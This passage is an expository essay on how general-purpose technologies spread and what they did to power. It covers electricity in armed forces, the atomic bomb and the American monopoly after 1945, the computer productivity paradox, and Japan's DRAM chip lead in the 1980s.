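Armed forces used electricity before most factories did. French troops lit up the Prussian lines around Paris with electric searchlights in 1870–71, and the Royal Navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, about ten years before American manufacturers first drove machines with motors. But electricity changed war gradually, through many separate uses, and the change continued until the Second World War. The atomic bomb went from a laboratory discovery to destroying a city in less than seven years. Even so, the United States could not dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly on the bomb.

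### What electricity did for armies and navies

In the late nineteenth century many people expected electricity to produce terrible new weapons. As late as 1911, an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that such forecasts failed because forecasters were looking for one decisive weapon. In its theory, a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces through a wide range of improvements, most of which take decades to spread, and indirectly by making industry more productive. The paper calls this process a general-purpose military transformation.

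Searchlights protected harbours from surprise night attacks, and in 1898 all the forts in New York harbour received dynamos to power them. In 1905 the American government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use, according to an earlier draft of the study, *Engines of Power* (2021). Electricity also changed naval gunnery. On older warships each crew aimed and fired its own gun. With director firing, a central station worked out the range with electrical instruments, and one officer fired all the guns at once with a single trigger. The dreadnought, a type of battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, needed this central control to hit distant targets.

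The naval historian Arthur Hezlet classed lighting, gun firing and ammunition handling as minor uses of electricity, only slightly better than the alternatives. Ding and Dafoe reply that the effect came from many such improvements combined. Radio was a bigger change. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their transmissions, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

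Electricity affected military power indirectly, through factories that had reorganised around electric motors. American manufacturers built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity explains only part of this output, since the United States also had far more workers and raw materials than either country.

### How long the armed forces took

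*Engines of power* gives dates for several military uses of electricity.

| Use | First equipment | First use in war | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain, with a patchy global network) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric gun firing at sea | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half of the British battle fleet has director firing) |

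Ding and Dafoe contrast these delays with the faster spread of the submarine, which they do not consider a general-purpose technology because it had few uses outside war and limited room for improvement. The United States Navy acquired the *Holland*, usually considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

That took 13 years, and naval radio took 14 years to get from the first British sets to a working network, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. It depends largely on which event starts the count. Ding and Dafoe measure electricity's delay from early breakthroughs such as the dynamo of 1866 and Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. But they measure the submarine's from the first modern boat, although inventors had been building primitive submarines since the eighteenth century.

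The better evidence for a long delay is that new uses of electricity kept appearing. Radar, one of the most important, did not play a major part in war until the 1940s, more than 50 years after Hertz's experiments. Ding and Dafoe date the end of the electrical transformation to the Second World War, when most military activities used electricity. A single electrical device could spread through a navy about as fast as the submarine did, but the whole set of uses took about 75 years to spread after the invention of the dynamo.

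Some causes of delay were the same as in factories. Armed forces needed skilled people, but before the First World War an American army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Coastal forts in the United States ran on direct current while civilian utilities were changing to alternating current, and the army eventually gave up its separate standard because it cost too much to maintain. Other causes were specific to the military. The United States Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers did not want distant superiors giving orders on their ships.

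### Britain, Russia and the submarine comparison

Ding and Dafoe's main prediction is that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They test it by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War.

The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research and foreign travel, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Its electrically fired mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to the Russian Mine School in 1877. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian operators jammed the radio transmissions of Japanese warships, which was the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat.

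Russia did not build on this lead. In August 1914 it sent two armies into East Prussia, one of which had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Russian staffs lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. At the Battle of Tannenberg the Germans captured about 100,000 men. Two American military signals specialists blamed the defeat largely on the almost total lack of communications.

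Ding and Dafoe trace the failure to Russian industry. Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, such as high-voltage transformers, which its manufacturers could not replace when the war cut off imports. It did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. The Mine School's experts, one of the few skilled groups in the country, could support one weapon but not a whole army.

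Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia might have fallen behind in every new technology because it was poor. Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 when the First World War began and had launched the world's first minelaying submarine, the *Krab*, in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels during the war, while Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916–17. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea. A submarine service needed a small group of specialists, which Russia could train despite its weak shipbuilding industry.

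The Baltic figures are a poor measure of the two countries' submarine forces, because Britain had several times as many submarines as Russia in 1914 and sent only a few there. Submarines were also partly an electrical technology, since they ran on batteries and electric motors under water. Russia lost at Tannenberg partly because of poor communications, but also because its two commanders failed to support each other and German railways carried a corps to attack the Russian flank.

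Germany and the United States are harder to fit into the theory than Russia. Both generated far more electricity per person than Britain before the war. Yet Britain beat Germany in radio intelligence, helped by its control of the undersea telegraph cables, and the American navy was slow to accept radio. A strong civilian industry may have been necessary for military electrification, but these cases suggest that it did not determine which industrial countries did best. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

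### Money, organisation and the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz puts organisations at the centre of his explanation. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in a 2010 book, holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must change to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) judges the money needed by the price of each unit and by whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. He says organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a service sees as its main task or threatens the status of its leading officers.

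Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's book, describes cases with different combinations of the two.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies tried to counter carriers or relied on an ally |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Some rich states built them, while many relied on American protection |
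| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it valued carriers mainly for aircraft that could spot where its battleships' shells fell. It had the world's best battleship fleet, run by officers who had made their careers in battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they came to use the carrier as a moving airfield whose aircraft could sink ships or bomb a port on their own.

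By the time Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Britain had lost its lead in carrier warfare. The Royal Air Force had controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the years between the wars, but that was probably not the only reason. Britain also expected to fight much of its next war in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, within range of airfields on land, while the United States and Japan were preparing for a war across the Pacific.

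After 1941, other countries could see how carriers worked, but few could copy them. Crews must launch and land aircraft on a moving deck while coordinating with escorts, submarines and other aircraft. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to build real competence. China commissioned its third carrier in 2025. Most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which could threaten carriers without their navies having to learn to operate them.

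Aircraft carriers count against any simple rule that narrow technologies transform war quickly. The first carrier entered service 23 years before Pearl Harbor, a longer period than naval radio took to spread through the British fleet. The dreadnought made older battleships nearly obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to narrow the gap with Britain's navy by building dreadnoughts.

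Organisational capacity is difficult to measure in advance. Horowitz uses the age of terrorist groups as a proxy for how rigid they are. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argue that group size would be a better measure. Horowitz also warns that explanations based on military culture can become circular, because nobody may know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

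### The dispute about levelling

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, expects general-purpose technologies to do more to level the balance of power than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes. Private firms drive general-purpose technologies, which have fairly low fixed costs, while prestige technologies need large sums from governments. On his view, if civilian firms around the world make a technology and sell it cheaply, weaker states can buy what stronger states have, and the military gap should narrow.

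Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion about AI if its military uses stay close to commercial ones, in which case he expects them to spread quickly and shorten first-mover advantages. But he writes that the gap between the great powers and everyone else could widen if the most important military algorithms have no civilian equivalent, or if only the richest states can afford the computing power to develop them.

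Ding and Dafoe distinguish adopting a technology from buying it. To electrify, an army that owns one dynamo still has to find electricians, maintain equipment, adapt it to dozens of tasks and replace wartime losses, all of which is easier with a large civilian industry nearby. General-purpose technologies will therefore reinforce the existing military order if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industries, but will favour a challenger if its industry is stronger.

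The disagreement is partly about what counts as power. Russia could jam Japanese radios in 1904 without an electrical industry to match Britain's, so a technology can narrow the gap between states in one particular use. Coordinating an army of hundreds of thousands by telephone and radio required more industry. Cheap weapons also help most with denial, which means increasing the losses a stronger opponent would suffer in an attack. German submarines nearly cut off Britain's food supply in 1917, but they could not give Germany control of the Atlantic for its own trade.

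The electrical evidence supports Ding and Dafoe on large systems, at least for countries as unequal in industrial development as Britain and Russia. For comparing two industrialised countries, Horowitz's emphasis on organisation seems more useful. His theory predicts the American navy's resistance to radio, which Ding and Dafoe themselves report. The same disagreement continues today. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries, while Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend partly on organisation, culture and doctrine.

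### Why the atomic bomb took less than seven years

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), written partly to guide people working on new technologies such as AI, divides the time from discovery to use into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The American government spent about $15 million during the minor commitment and more than a hundred times as much during the major one.

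The atomic bomb programme cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, or about 0.75 per cent of one year's national output. The United States spent that much on the war every nine days. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and had top priority for scarce materials from September 1942. Its managers rarely had to choose between methods for lack of money.

The project's managers used this freedom to work on several solutions at once. One type of bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it took about 60 per cent of the budget. The managers paid for several separation methods and found late in the war that they worked best in sequence. The other type used plutonium, which engineers could make in a reactor and extract chemically, but the bomb needed a much more difficult design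 that used explosives to crush the metal inwards. The project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other.

The bomb also avoided most of the delays that slowed electricity. It was a single product with one customer, the government, which did not need to make a profit from it. Nobody had to persuade thousands of factory owners to buy it, rebuild around it or retrain their workers. Two bombs were enough to affect the war. The air force could drop them from modified versions of a bomber it already flew, at a cost of $76 million for aircraft, training and logistics.

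The technology alone does not explain the speed, since Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had wartime atomic programmes and none built a bomb before the war ended. German scientists mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded it would not work in a reactor. The Americans also lost time, because the head of their uranium committee filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. It stayed there until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

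### Why the monopoly did not bring domination

Secretary of State James Byrnes tried to exploit the bomb almost at once. In September 1945 he reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Molotov did not give way, and their conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years communists took full control of Eastern Europe. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

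The United States had very few atomic bombs in the late 1940s. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven, none of them assembled. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) puts the total at barely 50 in June 1948. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) lists higher numbers, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949, but figures that the government later declassified are closer to Battle's. Secrecy also made planning harder. A war plan called Broiler assumed at least 100 bombs, about twice the real number. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (excerpted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

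Delivering atomic bombs was just as difficult. The Strategic Air Command, which the United States set up in 1946 for long-range bombing, had only 22 aircraft capable of carrying them in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, kept the bombs. The B-29 could not reach some Soviet targets and return, so air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions. The air force had poor maps and old photographs, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. It took years to build an air force that could fight a nuclear war, so Horowitz's view that nuclear weapons require little organisational change is true only of owning a few. When General Curtis LeMay took over the Strategic Air Command in October 1948, he dismissed its senior officers and brought in combat veterans.

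President Harry Truman did not want to pay for a much larger force. The armed services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 budget, but he requested a little over $14 billion from Congress, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviets. He was also unwilling to start a preventive war while the atomic monopoly lasted, although some Americans called for one.

The Soviet Union had the advantage on land. In 1948 American planners counted 175 Soviet divisions and 75 Eastern European ones, against fewer than 20 American and Western European divisions. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but planners still expected them to overrun much of Western Europe. An atomic attack on Soviet cities would not have stopped their advance quickly.

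In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a military committee under Harmon (1949) made the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. It assumed strikes on 70 cities with 28 million inhabitants and predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties. The committee expected Soviet industry to lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity and the oil industry to suffer badly. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its leaders to lose control. The country had kept fighting Germany through a war that killed more than 20 million of its people.

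The American monopoly on the bomb may still have had some effect. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, and the bomb let the United States promise to defend its allies with a much smaller army. But American officials concluded in November 1948 that Soviet leaders were not seeking a war, so nobody can say how much the bomb restrained them.

Soviet scientists needed help to catch up, and they got a good deal of it. Ord describes how spies in the American programme told them about plutonium and better reactor designs in 1943. Captured German uranium brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed one of the most valuable secrets, that a bomb would work, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme because it no longer had to fear spending a fortune on something impossible.

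The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American experts had not expected this before 1952, though *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* mentions a correct estimate of four or five years. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson suggested for a while that the explosion might have been a laboratory accident. Norris, Cochran and Arkin record that the United States had begun building its first mass-produced atomic bomb in March 1949, five months before its monopoly ended.

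## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1970–2005

In a book review in July 1987, the American economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In 1971, Intel had begun selling microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip. Companies had since bought computers in huge numbers, but American output per hour was growing only about half as fast as before 1973. Economists called this combination of heavy investment and little visible gain the productivity paradox. Productivity growth sped up in 1996, 25 years after the first microprocessor, and slowed again after about 2004.

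The table gives official growth rates for American business outside farming.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 1973–97 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% a year | 0.4% a year |

From 1995 to 2004, the dates that economists usually give for the revival, output per hour grew by 3.1 per cent a year.

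Investment in computers, by contrast, grew rapidly. *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998) reports that the computer sector, including software, grew by more than 26 per cent a year between 1982 and 1996, ten times the rate of the whole economy. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates that computers supplied 0.6 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 5 per cent in 1985 and 14 per cent in 1990.

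Productivity growth slowed while companies still had very few computers, so computers probably did not cause the slowdown. The harder question was why the computers of the 1980s did not restore that growth. Economists had four main answers: statisticians were missing some of the output, computers only moved profits from one firm to another, managers used them badly, or firms needed time to reorganise.

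### Errors in the statistics

Overstating inflation makes real output appear to grow more slowly than it does. In 1996 a commission under the economist Michael Boskin told the Senate that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. David checked whether this could explain the productivity slowdown. Total factor productivity had grown by 1.45 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989. Even if the whole 1.1-point error applied to output, and only after 1966, 0.3 points of the slowdown would remain unexplained. With a more realistic correction of 0.6 points, 0.8 points would remain. Nothing in the commission's findings suggested that the error had started in the late 1960s.

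The economy also shifted towards activities whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, trade and construction. Their share of private output averaged 50 per cent in 1947–69 and 60 per cent in 1969–90. This shift accounts for less than 12 per cent of the slowdown in output per hour.

Computers may have made some measurement errors larger. Between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, the number of running-shoe styles on sale in the United States rose from 5 to 285, partly because computers made it cheaper to design and stock many products. Statisticians usually don't add a new product to a price index until it has a substantial market share, so they miss the years when its price falls fastest. They also miss conveniences such as 24-hour airline booking. David thinks these errors matter but does not claim they explain the whole paradox.

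### Captured customers and wasted machines

A bank with better software can take customers from its rivals without increasing the output of banks as a group. Each bank would then have a good reason to buy computers, even though total productivity would not change. Studies of individual firms cannot easily rule this out, because they usually measure revenue, which includes business taken from competitors.

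If computers only moved profits between firms in an industry, the gains and losses should cancel out in the industry's total. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, finds evidence of real gains by comparing computer-intensive sectors with others. The productivity revival after 1995 is also hard to explain by transfers alone. Competition for customers can itself raise productivity. According to the consulting firm McKinsey, the American retailer Wal-Mart was about 40 per cent more productive than its competitors in 1987 but had only 9 per cent of its market. By the mid-1990s it had 27 per cent. As shoppers moved to the more efficient company, its rivals lost sales but average productivity in retailing rose.

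There is better evidence that companies wasted some of their computers. David reports that a personal computer could cost a company ten times its purchase price once training, support and maintenance were included. In the 1970s manufacturers developed word processors for specific office jobs, such as preparing contracts and insurance forms. More flexible, general-purpose personal computers replaced them in the mid-1980s, but employees then had to choose formats, learn new software and deal with breakdowns. Many companies used their personal computers mainly as terminals for an existing mainframe, so they paid for both systems.

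Still, the average large company seems to have recovered what it spent on computers. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* examines 600 large American firms between 1987 and 1994 and finds that computers contributed positively and significantly to output growth even within one year. Large firms may have managed their computers better than small ones, but poor management in general cannot explain why computers did so little for the whole economy.

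### Oliner and Sichel's arithmetic

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994) that people had expected too much of computers, which were too small a part of the capital stock to have much effect on growth. They updated the calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, but income from hardware was only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to output growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Software and communication equipment brought the total to about half a point, out of output growth of around 3 per cent.

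Economists could not observe computers' share of income directly, so they calculated what the machines had to earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a company needed about $68 a year from every $100 worth of personal computers. Most of that went towards replacing the machines. The fall in computer prices accounted for $34 and other depreciation for $30, which left a real net return of only $4.

This arithmetic explains why computers did not restore the growth rates of the 1960s. David objects that it does not explain the collapse of total factor productivity. The arithmetic also assumes that computers earned the same net return as other capital. Any wider gains, like those from electric motors, would have appeared in total factor productivity, which showed little sign of them before 1995.

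### Companies that reorganised

An American manufacturer of medical products, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt call MacroMed, installed computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between products. Its workers kept their old habits, such as long production runs and large stocks of parts, and productivity hardly improved. Managers then moved the equipment to a new site with new employees. The results were so good that the managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

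Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported in 1998 that firms that used computers and let teams and individual employees make more of the decisions were about 5 per cent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than before. In a 2003 study of 527 large firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the gains associated with computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year.

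Early studies found suspiciously high returns on computers, partly because the estimates included returns on other things firms had paid for alongside them. David notes that much of this excess disappears once researchers account for skilled workers, training and reorganisation. In a study of French manufacturers, accounting for the quality of the workforce was enough to eliminate it.

Good managers may have been more likely both to buy computers and to reorganise, so these comparisons do not prove that combining the two caused the gain, but they do make a delay plausible. The delay within a firm was only about five to seven years, much shorter than the 25 years between the microprocessor and the revival. The rest of the lag was the time it took for computers to become cheap and common, and for other firms to learn from the successful ones.

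### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money, and national accounts leave out most of what it produces. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts measured productivity. In their example, a company's employees build an online ordering system and teach customers to use it. While doing this, the employees cannot make goods, so the company seems to have become less productive.

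Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years they spend a tenth of their time developing and learning a new system. For the next five years the system lets them produce an extra $500,000 a year, and then it is obsolete.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of the new system built | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $10 million | None | $100,000 |
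| 1 and 2 | $9 million | $1 million a year | $90,000 |
| 3 to 7 | $10.5 million | None | $105,000 |

The company's efficiency never changed, but a statistician who counts only goods sees productivity fall by 10 per cent and then jump by almost 17 per cent in year 3. In the first two years its workers still produced $10 million a year, including the system. The additional $500,000 in later years is income from an asset that cost $2 million, a return of just under 7 per cent a year. If the statistician counted the system as capital, total factor productivity would be the same throughout.

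In a whole economy, some firms are building systems while others are already benefiting from them. The error in total factor productivity growth is then:

measured growth − true growth = (c × k) − (v × i)

The first term covers the hidden capital that firms are using, where c is its share of national income and k is its growth rate. Statisticians mistake its contribution for higher efficiency. The second term covers the hidden capital that firms are building, where v is its share of output and i is the growth of investment in it. Statisticians do not count this output.

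Early in a boom, hidden investment might be 2 per cent of output and grow by 20 per cent a year, while hidden capital earns 1 per cent of income and grows by 15 per cent. Measured growth would then be 0.25 percentage points a year too low. Later, hidden investment might be 3 per cent of output but grow by only 2 per cent a year, while hidden capital earns 4 per cent of income and grows by 8 per cent. Measured growth would then be 0.26 points too high. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The error disappears when hidden investment and hidden capital settle at the same steady growth rate.

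Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate how much investment the accounts miss. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded assets. In earlier work, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a wide margin of error. In the published version of the J-curve study, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that counting unrecorded investment linked to hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

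Share prices are an unreliable basis for this estimate because investors also pay for expected monopoly profits and sometimes overpay, as they did during the internet bubble of the late 1990s. The 2018 paper also finds that the gap linked to hardware became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. The J-curve may therefore describe the internet era well, but it explains less of the original paradox.

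Susanto Basu and three co-authors provided better evidence in 2003 by comparing American industries. Those that had invested heavily in computers and communications in the 1980s tended to have faster total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s. Among industries with similar earlier investment, those increasing their use of the technology fastest in the late 1990s tended to have slower productivity growth. One would expect this pattern if reorganisation first reduces output and later raises it.

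### Why growth revived after 1995

Oliner and Sichel had earlier explained why computers mattered so little, but by 2000 they were arguing that computers had become the main cause of faster growth. Business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, had more than quadrupled since 1995. American output per hour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s and by nearly 2.7 per cent a year in the second. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a percentage point of the increase to the growing use of computers, software and communication equipment, and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and their chips. Together these made up about two-thirds of the increase.

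Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, agreed that making computers had sped up productivity growth, but not that using them had. He estimated that much of the acceleration came from the business cycle, since productivity usually rises faster in a boom. The rest was about as large as the gain from making computers, which left no gain to attribute to the companies that used them. After the government revised its figures in 1999, Gordon's estimate of the lasting acceleration rose from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which left some room for other causes.

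Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, reached an even gloomier result by subtracting the disruption that new computers caused. In his calculation, computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s and would add about half a percentage point a year only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that Kiley exaggerated the temporary costs, because companies keep paying for support and training after a system is established.

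The recession of 2001 let economists test Gordon's view. Companies cut their spending on computers, but output per hour grew by 2.7 per cent that year and 4.3 per cent the next. Much of the growth now came from total factor productivity in industries that used computers, including retailing and wholesaling. This is hard to reconcile with a purely cyclical revival that helped only computer makers, and it fits the later part of the J-curve rather well.

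### Why the revival was short

Growth in output per hour fell to 1.1 per cent in 2006, two years before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. The crisis probably prolonged it, because companies invest less when sales are weak. Between 2007 and 2018 the American economy grew slightly less in total than it had between 1929 and 1940, a period that included the Great Depression.

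One likely cause of the slowdown is that the biggest gains from reorganising around computers happened only once. A retailer that uses barcodes and shared sales data to halve its stocks cannot make the same cut again the next year. Productivity growth slowed most in industries that made computers or used them heavily, which is consistent with their having used up the easiest improvements. Slower growth in capital per hour worked, including computers, also accounts for about a third of the overall slowdown.

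This explanation works less well outside the United States. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the joint research, Syverson (2022) notes that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many of them had never had an American-style revival, so something else must have slowed them down. Unmeasured investment is not a convincing answer for the United States either, because such investment was already growing fast in the 1990s, and counting it would raise growth both before and after 2004.

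If output per hour had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 instead of 3.1 per cent, it would have been about 13 per cent lower in 2004. The difference is a large gain for a rich country, but it came from a single temporary rise in the growth rate.

### Why Europe gained less from the same machines

European companies could buy the same computers and software as American companies, but their productivity growth did not speed up. The economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer compared output per hour in the United States and in the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004.

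| | 1973–95 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| European Union (15 countries) | 2.4% a year | 1.5% a year |

Europe had a smaller computer industry than the United States, so it gained less from making the machines. The larger difference was in services, especially retailing, wholesaling and business services. Many European governments restricted large shops and made it harder to dismiss workers, which may have discouraged companies from reorganising. Europe's growth also slowed because it had been catching up with the United States since the Second World War and had less left to copy by 1995.

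Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen separated the effects of management from those of regulation by comparing establishments within Britain, which all faced British rules and customers. Those belonging to American multinationals got more output from their computers than those belonging to other multinationals. Computers in British establishments also became more productive after American takeovers, but not after takeovers by other foreign companies. The economists attribute most of the advantage to how American managers hired, promoted, paid and dismissed people. This suggests that regulation was not the only obstacle, although European rules may have shaped how European managers learned to run their companies.

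Basu and his co-authors had suggested another possibility for Britain. British firms began investing heavily later than American ones, so in the late 1990s they might still have been reorganising, before seeing the benefits. If so, Britain should have had its own surge some years later. Instead, its productivity growth fell from 2.2 per cent a year in 1996–2005 to less than 0.5 per cent in 2006–17, although the financial crisis makes this an unfair test.

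From 1995 to 2006, the United States gained about 9 per cent on Europe in output per hour. If both had kept growing at their earlier rates, Europe would have gained about 14 per cent on the United States. Better use of computers therefore helped the United States keep its lead, but the relative gain was far too small to reorder the great powers in a decade.

### The dynamo and the computer

David had argued in 1990 that the delay was normal for a general-purpose technology. American factories had needed about 36 years to get from their first electric motors to the productivity surge of the 1920s. In the late 1980s, computers were roughly as common among business equipment as electric power had been in factories around 1900, so he thought it was too early to conclude that computers had failed. The revival after 1995 supported his case for waiting, and studies of individual firms supported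 his explanation for the delay. Companies that added personal computers but kept their mainframe resembled the factory owners who installed motors but kept their old shafts and belts.

Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in price measurement, objected that computers had become cheaper far faster than electricity ever did, so the history of electricity was a poor guide to the timetable for computers. David replied with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, which includes software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Triplett thought Sichel's figure understated the fall in computer prices, but David answered that larger and slower software used up much of the additional computing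 power.

The delays in electrification and computing had different causes. Long-lived steam engines had slowed electrification, but a personal computer lasted only about five years, so old machines held companies back much less than old habits, software and skills did. Productivity growth revived earlier than David's reasoning implied. He had shown mathematically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it has passed the halfway point of its diffusion. He estimated that computers supplied a little under 38 per cent of equipment services in 1997, when growth had already picked up.

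David warned against using the comparison as a forecast and wrote that similar statistics for the two technologies were probably coincidental. But in 2000 he expected portable devices designed for particular tasks, along with working from home, to bring wider gains, much as separate motors had in factories. Smartphones spread quickly after 2007, but they were general-purpose machines, not the specialised tools he had expected. American output per hour grew by only 0.8 per cent a year between 2010 and 2018.

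## Computers in the American contest with Japan and the Soviet Union

In the late 1980s Japanese companies made nearly all the newest memory chips, and a poll found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Within a few years Japan had stopped gaining on the United States, and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Computers explain less of either outcome than many people have supposed, but their effect on military power is easier to see. In 1991, 20 years after the first microprocessor, an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost about 240 soldiers.

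### Japan's lead in memory chips

Japan's challenge centred on the DRAM, the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Each generation stored four times as much as the one before. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) give the peak market share of each country's companies, excluding chips that firms such as IBM made for their own use.

| Generation of DRAM | American companies | Japanese companies |
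|---|---|---|
| 1K | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 83% | 17% |
| 16K (1976) | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 29% | 71% |
| 256K (1982) | 8% | 92% |
| 1M (1985) | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 2% | 98% |

Japanese companies won the market for DRAM memory chips by manufacturing well. For the 64K chip they chose a conservative design that suited their existing methods, while American companies tried radical designs and ran into production problems. Japanese defect rates were probably between a tenth and a half of American ones. Japan's chipmakers also belonged to large electronics groups, which could pay for new plants during recessions, when American chip companies were cutting investment. In 1985 prices collapsed, and all but two of the American companies that sold chips to others stopped making DRAMs. By 1989 Japan had about 51 per cent of the world market for all semiconductors and the United States 38 per cent.

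Many commentators expected Japan to dominate microprocessors next. The journalist David Halberstam wrote in 1983 that Japan's industrial rise would be America's most difficult challenge for the rest of the century. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would eventually convert its economic strength into military power. The leading-sector theory supported these forecasts, since Japan had a near-monopoly in a young, fast-growing industry.

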